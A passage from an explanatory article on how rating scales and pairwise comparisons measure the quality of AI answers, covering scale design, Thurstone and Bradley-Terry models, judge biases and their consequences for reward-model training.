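Shortening a scale after collecting the ratings can also reduce precision even when overall validity barely changes. Van Bebber and colleagues studied a Dutch distress questionnaire whose users routinely merge the top three of five answers. Merging lowered correlations with other measures by less than 0.02, but it made the estimates less precise for people with medium and high distress, whom the three separate answers had helped distinguish. A developer who merged ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would likewise lose precision mainly among the better model responses, where it matters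 most for choosing between good systems.

### How raters use the scale

Response styles also reduce the number of points a scale has in practice. A rater who never gives a 1 or a 5, a habit known as end-aversion, turns a five-point scale into a three-point one, which keeps at most 81% of the variance in quality. On a seven-point scale, the same rater would still use five points, which keep up to 92%. This is a reason to choose seven points even if people can distinguish only five levels.

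Such habits are common. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, Kutscher and Eid (2024) let people choose their own scale for a questionnaire, and only 55–58% of them showed ordinary response behavior. This was still an improvement of 12–15% over scales the researchers assigned.

Researchers disagree particularly about the middle option. Simms told the University at Buffalo (2019), in *Strongly agree*, that people often choose the midpoint because they are unsure or want to finish quickly, which "adds noise, not signal". Simms therefore prefers six options. Cox recommended an odd number whenever a neutral opinion makes sense. The survey analysis that Maitland describes partly reconciles these views, since three-point scales were less reliable than two- or four-point scales, but five-point scales were not clearly worse than four- or six-point scales.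 A midpoint therefore seems to do the most harm on a three-point scale, where it makes up a third of the options.

People also adjust their thresholds to what they are judging. Viswanathan and Sudman describe a theory that raters stretch the scale to cover the range of items in front of them and try to use each label for a fixed share of those items. If so, someone rating a batch of excellent answers would give some of them low marks. An answer rated 3 in that batch might be better than one rated 4 in an ordinary batch, so developers cannot safely compare the average ratings of two batches unless some answers appear in both.

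Verbal anchors, the words attached to the points, also move the thresholds. French-Lazovik and Gibson (1984), in *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters*, studied why most ratings of people's performance cluster near the top. They found that the usual labels are more negative than their designers believe, which pushes raters toward the high end. When they used labels based on the real range of performance, the averages and the shape of the distribution changed. Better wording could therefore spread out lopsided ratings without adding points.

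Labeling every point usually helps. *Rating scales: numeric values may change the meaning of scale labels* cites evidence that fully labeled scales are more reliable than scales with labels only at the ends. Full labels also seem to protect against irrelevant cues. *Should I label all scale points or just the end points* describes web surveys in which the color of a scale's shading influenced answers unless every point had a label.

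However, it is hard to find many short, distinct labels, which limits the length of a fully labeled scale. Based on health questionnaires, *The importance of rating scales in measuring patient-reported outcomes* recommends at most five labeled categories for most questions and up to seven for overall judgments, and advises against unlabeled scales from 0 to 10. In *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire among adults*, respondents could not reliably distinguish the lower and middle categories of a seven-point scale, and the researchers recommended cutting it to five or six points.

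### Unequal steps

In the four-answer example, relabeling the scale reversed the order of two averages. Changing the number on a single label can also do this. Suppose one AI system gets ratings of 2, 2 and 5 on three prompts, and another gets 3, 3 and 4. The first averages 3 and the second 3.33, so the second seems better. If the top label is then numbered 8 instead of 5, and raters judge every answer as before, the first system's ratings become 2, 2 and 8. Their average is 4, which puts the first system ahead.

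The order reverses when the top label is worth more than 6, which makes the step up from 4 more than twice as large as the others. Whether that is realistic depends on how raters use the scale. *The importance of rating scales in measuring patient-reported outcomes* estimated the widths of the categories in questionnaires about eyesight. For one five-category question about severity, the three inner categories had widths of 2.17, 1.43 and 0.54 logits (the unit of latent quality in a logistic model), so the widest was four times as wide as the narrowest. On another questionnaire, the two inner categories were almost equal, at 1.50 and 1.39. The end categories are unbounded and have no measurable width, so the data provide the least information about the step to the top label, which determines the order in the example.

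Designers can try to make the steps more equal. *Choosing Response Categories for Summated Rating Scales* (1976) measured how far apart 107 undergraduates judged common labels for agreement, evaluation and frequency to be, so that designers could choose evenly spaced ones. Longer scales may also help. A study of students in Macau, summarized in *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*, found that ratings from 0 to 10 were closer to an interval scale than ratings on shorter scales.

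### When averaging is safe

Many researchers treat ratings as roughly interval data, and a good argument for this is that unequal steps usually have little effect on correlations. For the earlier rater who gives half of all answers a 5, scoring the labels 1 to 5 keeps 75% of the variance in quality. The best possible scores for the same labels would keep 78%, so assuming equal steps loses only 3 percentage points, far less than the poorly placed thresholds lose.

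Max's calculations also support the conclusion that equal steps are a good approximation if quality is roughly normal and raters spread their marks sensibly. With five labels, the best equally spaced thresholds and values keep 91.8% of the variance, compared with 92.0% when the spacing can vary. With seven labels, the figures are 95.3% and 95.6%.

That argument covers how well ratings track quality across many answers. It does not guarantee that two particular systems' averages will be in the right order. Developers can check whether the order depends on the spacing between labels by comparing, for each point on the scale, the share of each system's ratings at or above it. If one system's share is at least as large at every point and larger at some point, its average will be higher whatever increasing numbers they assign to the labels.

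The two systems above fail this test. All of the second system's ratings are 3 or higher, compared with a third of the first's, but only the first system has a 5. Which one is better depends on how much a top answer is worth compared with two mediocre ones, and the ratings alone don't determine that.

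## Can choices between two answers show how much better one is?

Choices between two answers can show how much better one is, but only if people choose inconsistently. If a rater always picks the better answer, the choices show only which one is better. But if the rater sometimes picks the worse answer, and more often when the two are close in quality, the share of choices each answer wins reflects the gap between them. Developers can recover that gap if they know how raters' judgments vary and have enough comparisons, but both conditions are hard to meet.

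### Consistent choices show only order

A noiseless comparison shows only which answer has the higher latent quality, and repeating it adds no information. The true values in the earlier four-answer example, 1, 2, 2.5 and 6, predict the same wins as 0, 0.1, 50 and 51, even though the gap between the second and third answers is the smallest in the first set and the largest in the second.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of various kinds. They found that noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity than noiseless ones, because the error rate depends on how much better one option is. They also found that noiseless comparisons are not always enough to find the best course of action when outcomes are uncertain.

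Raters' errors show how much better one answer is only if they become rarer as the gap in quality grows. Suppose a rater knows which answer is better but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The better answer then wins 90% of comparisons whether the gap is 0.5 or 5.

### From frequencies to gaps

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Thurstone (1927) worked out how to measure gaps from this kind of inconsistency. People who compare the same two samples of handwriting on different occasions do not always choose the same one. Thurstone reasoned that each look at a sample produces an impression of its quality, and that these impressions vary around a typical value. The person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment.

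Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it so that the impressions follow a normal distribution. The difference between two impressions is then also normal, which gives the law of comparative judgment:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the typical impressions of the two samples, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of those impressions, and r is the correlation between them. x₁₂ is the share of choices that sample 1 wins, converted into standard deviations, so it is 0 for a share of 50% and 1 for a share of 84%.

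The full law has too many unknowns to solve, because each pair supplies one equation but can have its own correlation r. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes that all impressions are uncorrelated and vary equally. If that variation is the unit of measurement, the law becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.414x₁₂. A sample that wins 84% of the time is therefore 1.41 units better.

The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure but a different noise shape. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by assuming that the difference between two noisy scores follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. If answer i wins a share p of its comparisons with answer j, turning the formula around gives

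rᵢ − rⱼ = log [p / (1 − p)].

C beats B 62.2% of the time, and log(0.622 / 0.378) is 0.5, the true gap. Similarly, D's 97.1% win rate against C gives 3.5, and its 99.3% win rate against A gives 5. The raters' inconsistency has the same effect here as dither.

### How many comparisons a gap takes

The Fisher information that one comparison provides about the gap has the same formula as for a thumb, p(1 − p), where p is now the probability that the better answer wins. When it wins, the slope of the log probability with respect to the gap is 1 − p. When it loses, the slope is −p. The average squared slope is therefore

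p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

With n comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about 1 / √(np(1 − p)). Reaching a standard error of 0.25 therefore takes about 16 / [p(1 − p)] comparisons.

| Pair | Gap | Better answer wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and B | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.235 | 68 |
| D and C | 3.5 | 97.1% | 0.028 | 560 |
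| D and A | 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 2,400 |

A single comparison puts D and A in the right order 99.3% of the time, but measuring the gap between them takes 2,400 comparisons. The estimate of a large gap depends on rare wins by the worse answer. If D wins 98 of 100 comparisons with A, the estimated gap is 3.9, and if it wins 99, the estimate is 4.6. If C beats B 63 times instead of 62, the estimated gap between them changes by only 0.04. Thurstone gave less weight to extreme shares for this reason.

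In about half of all sets of 100 comparisons, D would beat A every time, and the best-fitting gap would be infinite. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved more generally that the worst-case error is unbounded unless developers assume some limit on how far apart the qualities can be.

Large gaps have the largest absolute error, which is the kind of error that matters when developers average quality over many answers. Small gaps are harder to measure as a percentage of their size. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gap takes about 1,700 comparisons for C and B, 290 for D and C, and 600 for D and A.

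Developers can also measure a large gap in steps. If they had an answer with a quality of 3.5, halfway between A and D, they could compare it with A and with D, then add the two gaps. That would take about 910 comparisons instead of 2,400.

### The shape of the noise

All these figures assume that the noise is logistic. If developers apply Thurstone's Case V to the same win rates, the gap between D and A is 7.9 times the gap between C and B, not 10 times. The two models use different units, but this does not affect the ratio. The shape of the noise matters most for large gaps because the two distributions differ most in how often rare upsets occur.

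Developers can test the shape with enough repeated comparisons, because the gaps between answers have to add up. In the example, Case V makes C 1.3 units better than A and D 2.7 units better than C, so D should be 4.0 units better than A. The direct comparison gives only 3.5. Thurstone proposed this kind of check and expected only one shape to pass it. But the difference is hard to detect, since D would beat A 99.7% of the time with a gap of 4.0 and 99.3% of the time with a gap of 3.5.

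*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defends the logistic shape. Among models that give each item the same average score, Bradley-Terry leaves the results of comparisons as uncertain as possible, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. This makes the model a sensible default, but it is not evidence that raters behave as the model assumes.

Occasional misclicks distort the largest gaps most. If raters press the wrong button 2% of the time, the formula estimates D's lead over A as 3.6 instead of 5, but C's lead over B as 0.48 instead of 0.5. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) measured a similar error in simulations. When the noise was normal instead of logistic, the Bradley-Terry estimate of one score had a bias of more than 0.16, while a method that did not assume a shape for the noise had almost none. When the noise was logistic, Bradley-Terry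 was usually less biased than the other method.

Some researchers avoid assuming a shape. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, trains language models without specifying one and warns that the wrong shape can bias the inferred rewards and the model trained on them. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use only the direction of each preference. They make a small random change to a model, have raters compare batches of output from the old and new versions, and move the model toward the version that wins the most votes. This avoids estimating gaps, but raters must judge which batch is better on average, which requires weighing large and small differences themselves. Zhang and Ying doubt that people can do so accurately for large batches.

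### Equal noise and linked answers

Even if the noise has the right shape, its amount has to be the same for every pair. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone showed why with three imaginary samples of handwriting. Judges' impressions of each sample vary 1.5 times as much as their impressions of the one before. Each sample is also better than the one before by one standard deviation of the impressions of that earlier sample. The gap between the second and third samples is therefore 1.5 times the gap between the first and second, but judges choose the better sample 71% of the time in both pairs.

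AI answers probably vary in this way too. Raters may judge short factual replies consistently but vary widely on long essays. If their judgments of essays are twice as noisy, an essay that is better by 2 units wins 73% of the time, the same as a factual reply that is better by 1. A reward model that assumes equal noise would then learn half the true gap between the essays.

Developers also need a chain of comparisons linking any two answers whose quality they want to compare. In a typical dataset, raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so no chain connects different prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that each prompt's scores therefore have an arbitrary zero point. Developers can compare the gap between two answers to a cooking question with the gap between two answers to a legal question, if the choices are equally noisy. But they cannot tell from the choices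 alone whether the best cooking answer is better than the best legal one.

### One label per pair

To estimate how much better one answer is from how often it wins, we need repeated comparisons of the same pair, but preference datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. A single label shows which answer won but not how often it would win if the comparison were repeated.

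A reward model partly makes up for this because it learns from features that recur across prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, all on different prompts, and in each pair the only difference is that one answer includes a worked example. If raters choose the answer with the example 731 times, the reward model can learn that an example is worth about 1 unit, even though no pair appears twice.

That works only if the example is worth about the same in every pair. Suppose it is worth 4 units in half the pairs and nothing in the rest, and the reward model cannot distinguish the two kinds. Raters choose the answer with the example 98% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second, or 74% overall. The model then learns a gap of 1.05 for every pair, although the average gap is 2.

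A very flexible reward model has the opposite problem. If it can memorize each label, it can keep lowering its training penalty by widening every gap, so the gap sizes it learns depend on when training stops. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) found signs of overfitting in a reward model that learned from single labels. A third pass through the training data cut its accuracy on new pairs from 74.2% to 70.9%, although its score on a separate benchmark rose slightly.

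How well a reward model generalizes also depends on which comparisons it learned from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) established how quickly neural reward models converge when raters compare only a few of the possible pairs. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measured how well the comparisons in four public datasets cover the differences that matter in a common test set, a property they call connectivity. They trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset. The model trained on the test set's own dataset ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly. The one trained on the best-connected dataset got 78%, and two trained on poorly connected safety datasets got 74% and 75%. The experiment tested only the order within each pair, and the correct order came from another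 reward model, so it does not show how accurately any of the models learned the sizes of the gaps between answers.

More data cannot remove the error caused by a model that does not fit the choices. Pukdee and colleagues also simulated choices that no set of Bradley-Terry scores could reproduce. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for choices that did fit the model.

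Bradley-Terry can even fit the data perfectly and produce score gaps unrelated to strength of preference. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it always fits when the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two sources, such as a good text generator and a bad one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good generator is to produce it than the bad one. An answer that is ten times more likely to come from the good generator scores 2.3, whether readers would find it slightly better or far better.

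Response times could provide some of the missing information, because people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can reveal preferences without any assumption about the shape of the noise, provided the times satisfy a simple condition. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models to treat faster choices by the same person as stronger preferences. With simulated raters, this method needed only 61–83% of the data to match ordinary training.

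Estimating preference strength from response times failed with real raters. The reward model scored 47.2% on a benchmark, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training and 47.7% when the researchers assigned strengths at random. This may not have been a fair test of response times, since the recorded times included filling in other ratings and writing justifications.

### Noticeable or important?

One objection is that choice frequencies, even when measured perfectly, show how easily raters notice a difference rather than how much they care about it. Whitfill and Slocum describe two pairs of answers. In the first, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. The better answer wins nearly every time in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry assigns them similar gaps.

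Thurstone's full law explains how an answer can win so often just because a typo was corrected. When two answers are almost identical, anything that affects a rater's impression of one affects the other almost equally, so the correlation r is close to 1 and most of the noise cancels out. Suppose correcting the typo is worth 0.1 units, impressions have a standard deviation of 1, and r is 0.999. The corrected answer wins 98.7% of the time. Case V assumes r is zero, so it would estimate a gap of 3.2 units, about 30 times too large.

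Choice frequencies can also understate important differences. Suppose one of two answers contains a dangerous error in a drug dose. If 80% of raters miss the error and choose at random, while the other 20% always choose the correct answer, the correct answer wins only 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a gap of 0.41, smaller than the gap between B and C.

One reply comes from random utility theory, which economists use to analyze choices. It assumes that the value a person places on an option has a stable part and a random part, and that the person picks the option with the higher total. A better option wins consistently only if its advantage is large compared with the random part, so how often it wins does measure how much better it is, relative to the size of the random part. On this view, the typo looks important only because the two answers are otherwise identical.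 If two independently written answers were equally good, correcting a typo worth 0.1 in one of them would raise its win rate from 50% to 52.5%, while correcting a medical error worth 5 would raise it to 99.3%.

The reply is right about pairs like these if raters notice both errors and the random part varies equally in both comparisons. Ordinary preference data probably come closer to meeting the second condition than pairs that developers create by editing one answer. Pukdee and colleagues also single out edited pairs as data that Bradley-Terry may not fit, though for a different reason. But the reply does not justify trusting frequencies by default because, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note, choices reveal preferences only under assumptions about the random part.

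The reply also fails in practice when both differences are very large. Suppose one medical error is worth 7 units and another is worth 14. An answer that corrects either error would win more than 99.9% of the time. Measuring the gap with a standard error of 0.25 would take about 17,600 comparisons for the first error and 19 million for the second.

In such cases, it is better to ask about importance directly. Thurstone's method measures whatever quality people compare, and *The Measurement of Value* describes how he used it to measure the seriousness of offenses. Instead of choosing between two answers, raters could choose which of two corrections matters more. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking differences in this way determines the latent qualities except for their zero point and unit.

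Choices between gambles can also show how much better one answer is, even when the rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose a rater can have answer C for certain, or an even chance of A or D. Choosing the gamble shows that D's advantage over C is larger than C's advantage over A, which ordinary noiseless comparisons cannot show. Skalse and colleagues include such choices in their analysis. The method assumes that people judge a gamble only by its average value. Someone who dislikes risk might choose C even though the gamble is better on average, and the estimated gap between C and D would then be too small.

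## Is it more accurate to score answers or to compare them?

People usually rank answers more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them one at a time. But the advantage is small for some kinds of judgment, and comparing also gives more weight to minor differences, such as a confident tone, that may be unrelated to quality.

### Why scores seem to hold more information

A score can take many values, while a choice between two answers can take only two. We can also turn any two scores into a choice by checking which is higher, but we can't turn a choice back into scores. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on a set of data can add information about what the data measure. If q stands for the answers' qualities, s for their scores and f(s) for the order of those scores, then

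I(q; f(s)) ≤ I(q; s),

where I is the information that one quantity provides about another. It seems to follow that developers should always collect scores.

The theorem is correct, but it covers only an order calculated from the scores. A rater who compares two answers makes a new judgment, which may contain information that the scores lack. In the four-answer example, B and C both got a 3, but the same rater could tell them apart in a direct comparison. Comparing may also be less noisy than scoring. Suppose a rater scores answers on an unlimited scale, with noise of standard deviation 1. C then gets a higher score than B 64% of the time. If the noise in a direct comparison has a standard deviation of 0.5, the rater prefers C 84% of the time.

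### Seven experiments

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether direct comparisons are less noisy than scores. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and randomly assigned each person to score or to compare. Scorers answered each question with a number, such as the distance between two cities or the share of a box that a circle filled. Comparers saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer.

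The researchers then turned the scores into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Two tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, had no correct answers, so their "error" is how often people disagreed with each other. In 2015, Shah and colleagues published revised figures for the same seven tasks.

| Task | Errors, 2014 (comparing / scoring) | Errors, 2015 (comparing / scoring) | Median time, 2015 (comparing / scoring) |
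|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

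In the 2014 figures, comparing produced fewer errors than scoring on every task, and its largest lead was 29 points, on distances. The revision cut that lead to 3 points and put scoring slightly ahead on taglines, probably the task most like rating an AI system's answers. Comparing still did better on six tasks, which supports the researchers' view that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. But its lead was large only for circles and piano notes, which people can judge directly by eye or ear.

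Comparing also took less time on every task. Two of the times are different in the 2014 figures, which list 305 seconds for scoring distances and 144 for comparing paragraphs by their spelling mistakes. However, these times are for the whole task. If each question appeared in only one pair, comparers gave half as many answers and may have been no faster per answer.

For three tasks, the researchers also combined the judgments of five randomly chosen people and repeated this 100 times. They measured the accuracy of the resulting order with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Comparing gave a more accurate order than scoring on all three tasks, with a tau of 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling, 0.55 against 0.09 for distances, and 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes. When estimating the actual values, comparing had about half the squared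 error of scoring for distances. Its lead for piano notes was within the margin of error, and the two formats were almost equal for spelling.

The result for distances is doubtful. Scorers who order 80% of pairs correctly, as the revised figures imply, would each have a tau of about 0.6, and combining five of them should not reduce it to 0.09. A tau of 0.09 fits the original error rate of 46% much better, yet the 2015 paper repeats the same tau. A few wild guesses could have distorted the averages, or one of the figures may be wrong.

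### How much noise tips the balance

Shah and colleagues also compared the two formats mathematically. Suppose raters make n judgments about d answers, whose qualities all lie between −B and B. Scores have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c, and comparisons follow Thurstone's model with noise σ. The researchers calculated the minimax risk, which is the expected squared error of the best possible estimation method in the case where it does worst. If raters score every answer equally often, each answer gets n/d scores, and the risk per answer is

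σ_c² d / n.

If they compare every pair equally often, the risk per answer lies between

0.0008 κ σ² d / n and (5 / κ²) σ² d / n.

Here κ = p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an answer of quality B beats one of quality −B. All three expressions contain the factor d / n, so with enough judgments, the choice between formats depends only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities, not on the number of answers or judgments.

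The bounds are too loose to show which method is more accurate in most real cases. If B and σ are both 1, κ is 0.022, and the upper bound is more than 500 million times the lower one. Comparing is then certain to be more accurate only if scores are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons. The 2015 paper leaves finding the exact boundary to future work.

When many answers are close in quality, scoring estimates the gap between any two of them with a variance of 2σ_c² d / n, while comparing every pair equally often gives a variance of about (π/2)σ² d / n. Comparing is therefore more precise if σ is less than 1.13σ_c. A rater who silently scored both answers and subtracted would have a σ of 1.41σ_c, so to reach that threshold, seeing the answers together has to remove at least a fifth of that noise. It has to remove more when the gaps are wide, because choices that nearly always go the same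 way provide little information.

Shah and colleagues advise running a pilot in both formats, using items whose true values are known, and measuring the noise in each. Suppose the scores have a noise of 1 point, and raters choose correctly 80% of the time between answers whose true scores are 1 point apart. Under Thurstone's model, the comparison noise σ is then 1 / 0.84, or 1.19. This is just above the threshold, so the two formats are about equally precise.

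AI answers rarely have known true values, but developers can measure how often raters repeat their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Repeating judgments shows that comparisons of AI answers can be very noisy too, but it doesn't detect bias.

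### Ratings and choices for the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 of a language model's answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers. They reported that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time. For human raters, most of that disagreement involves ties. In 45% of 500 pairs, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14% of pairs and the same winner in 27%.

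Much of the disagreement is probably noise. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's choice matched the majority of three others, counting half a match when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Counted the same way, ratings and choices matched 63.1% of the time, so changing the format changed the verdict about as often as changing the rater did.

The format can still affect which AI system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to 553 new prompts. They measured how often the picked answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged by choosing, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively.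 Choices therefore separated the two systems, but the 0.7-point difference under ratings is far too small to be reliable evidence that the order reversed.

Professional translators gave similar results. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same translators judge the same machine translations in different ways. In one, they marked and graded the errors in a single translation, which produced a score. In another, they saw two translations and said which was better, which cost about two-thirds as much. The two methods gave the same result for only 55% of individual passages. But both methods ranked the systems the same way in nine of ten pairs of systems, because much of the noise in single passages averages out.

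In the tenth pair, the error scores favored one system (p = 0.029) and the choices slightly favored the other (p = 0.258). Neither method was consistently more sensitive. In two of the other pairs, the choices showed a clear difference that the error scores did not. Choosing also barely improved agreement between translators. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.24 for Chinese to English, and from 0.23 to 0.24 for English to German.

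The gain was larger when experts judged art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. The experts made about 12 comparisons for every rating, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. Part of the advantage probably comes from the coarse rating scale, since ranking 50 paintings with only five possible ratings produces many ties.

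However, the experts compared paintings only within a category, so their choices could not show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting. Zhao and colleagues used ratings on which the experts closely agreed to put all the categories on one scale. They then turned the comparisons into scores using two methods. The two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average with those ratings as fixed points, and by 0.28 without them. The two formats may therefore be more useful together than alone. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) also combined them, collecting choices for AI answers that already had ratings. A reward model trained on both ranked first among more than 140 models on a public benchmark.

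### Small differences, real and irrelevant

Comparing draws attention to whatever differs between two answers, which helps when the difference matters. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested AI judges of recorded speech. When the researchers padded recordings with silence, one judge gave about 85% of them the same score as before but preferred the padded version in only 7% of comparisons.

The same sensitivity makes comparisons easier to distort. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, without changing its content. Four AI judges then reversed their verdict in about 35% of comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they scored the answers instead. The corrected typo in the earlier example had a similar effect.

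Part of the reason the rewriting had little effect on scores is probably that they are too coarse to register small changes of any kind. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85–93% of the time. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested answers that broke one or more formatting instructions. Making these answers more assertive greatly reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions. Scores remained about as accurate as before, so the judges still detected the faults when scoring, despite the more assertive tone.

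People show a similar pattern. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with notes written by a person and by an AI system when they judged each note separately. When asked which annotator they preferred, 44% chose the AI and 23% the person, partly because of the AI's clarity and tone. This choice wasn't necessarily less accurate, since clear writing is part of what makes a note useful. But separate judgments are safer if developers want to measure only correctness.

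Forcing a judge to choose can also produce a winner where there is no real difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when two AI judges scored competing answers out of 10, the average gap between the answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, with no significant advantage for either side. The same judges still picked winners when they had to choose, and often changed their pick when asked again. Allowing ties may not be enough to prevent this. The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested could declare a tie, but did so for only 2–7% of equally good answers. The human translators declared ties more often, for 16–19% of pairs.

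Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how reliably a single AI judge could tell AI systems apart if it judged unlimited questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, current judges reached between 0.80 and 0.93 when they scored answers from 0 to 5, depending on the set of questions. Comparisons reached 0.99, though that estimate comes from only 11 systems. But the order of the answers also biased the comparisons. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer appeared first than when it appeared second, which is more than the typical improvement of 7 points in 53 published comparisons. Developers can cancel this bias by showing every pair in both orders.

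### Scoring answers side by side

Raters can also score two answers while looking at both, which keeps the scale and may reduce the noise. *MENLO* (2025) tested this with AI judges that rated how natural text sounded in 47 languages. The judges' accuracy at identifying the better answer was up to 18 points higher when they scored two answers together than when they scored each alone. Giving the judges a few scored examples instead helped much less.

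Song and colleagues tried the same approach with their translators, who marked errors in two translations side by side. For English to German, agreement between translators rose from 0.23 to 0.36, far more than when they only chose the better translation. For Chinese to English, it rose only from 0.22 to 0.25.

The error marks suggest why side-by-side comparison helps. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same mistake, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them side by side. Translators who scored them separately had often penalized one system for a mistake that the other had also made.

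## When does missing strength of preference lead training to the wrong model?

Training can produce the wrong model when improving the answers to some prompts makes the answers to others worse. Comparisons show which changes are improvements but not which ones matter most, so training may make one answer much worse while making several others slightly better. Even unlimited, error-free comparisons do not prevent this. How often this happens in practice is less certain.

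### When order is enough

If a model could learn its answer to each prompt separately, training would require only a ranking of the answers to each prompt. The model would give the best available answer to every prompt, so no other model could do better, however much each prompt mattered.

Real models cannot do this, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. Developers also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 prompts while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss. The model had not trained on these prompts, so some of the increases may come from imperfect learning rather than unavoidable trade-offs.

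In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while a second model improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, so counting wins favors it, even though the first is better by 99.6 units overall.

### Two preferences, one dataset

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only rankings of answers can always avoid this mistake. Suppose training can produce only two models, M and W, which differ on two prompts. M answers a medical question better, and W edits a cover letter better. A hospital values the medical improvement at 5 units and the better letter at 1, so it prefers M. A recruitment agency values them at 1 and 5, so it prefers W.

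The hospital and the agency agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their raters produce identical comparisons. A training method that uses only those comparisons must produce the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the two datasets remain identical at any size.

The theorem shows that every method using only the order of preference is sometimes wrong, but not how often or by how much. It assumes that each label correctly identifies the better answer, so it doesn't rule out inferring strength of preference from how often raters choose inconsistently.

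Whitfill and Slocum also show what information is missing. If preferences between models satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory, the value of a model π is

U(π) = Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y),

where π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the value of that answer, including how much the prompt matters. Adding 10 to every r for one prompt raises every model's total by 10, so it doesn't change which model is best. The arbitrary zero point that comparisons leave for each prompt is therefore harmless here. Multiplying every r for one prompt by 10 can change which model is best, so developers need to measure the gaps for all prompts in the same unit.

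### Distortion

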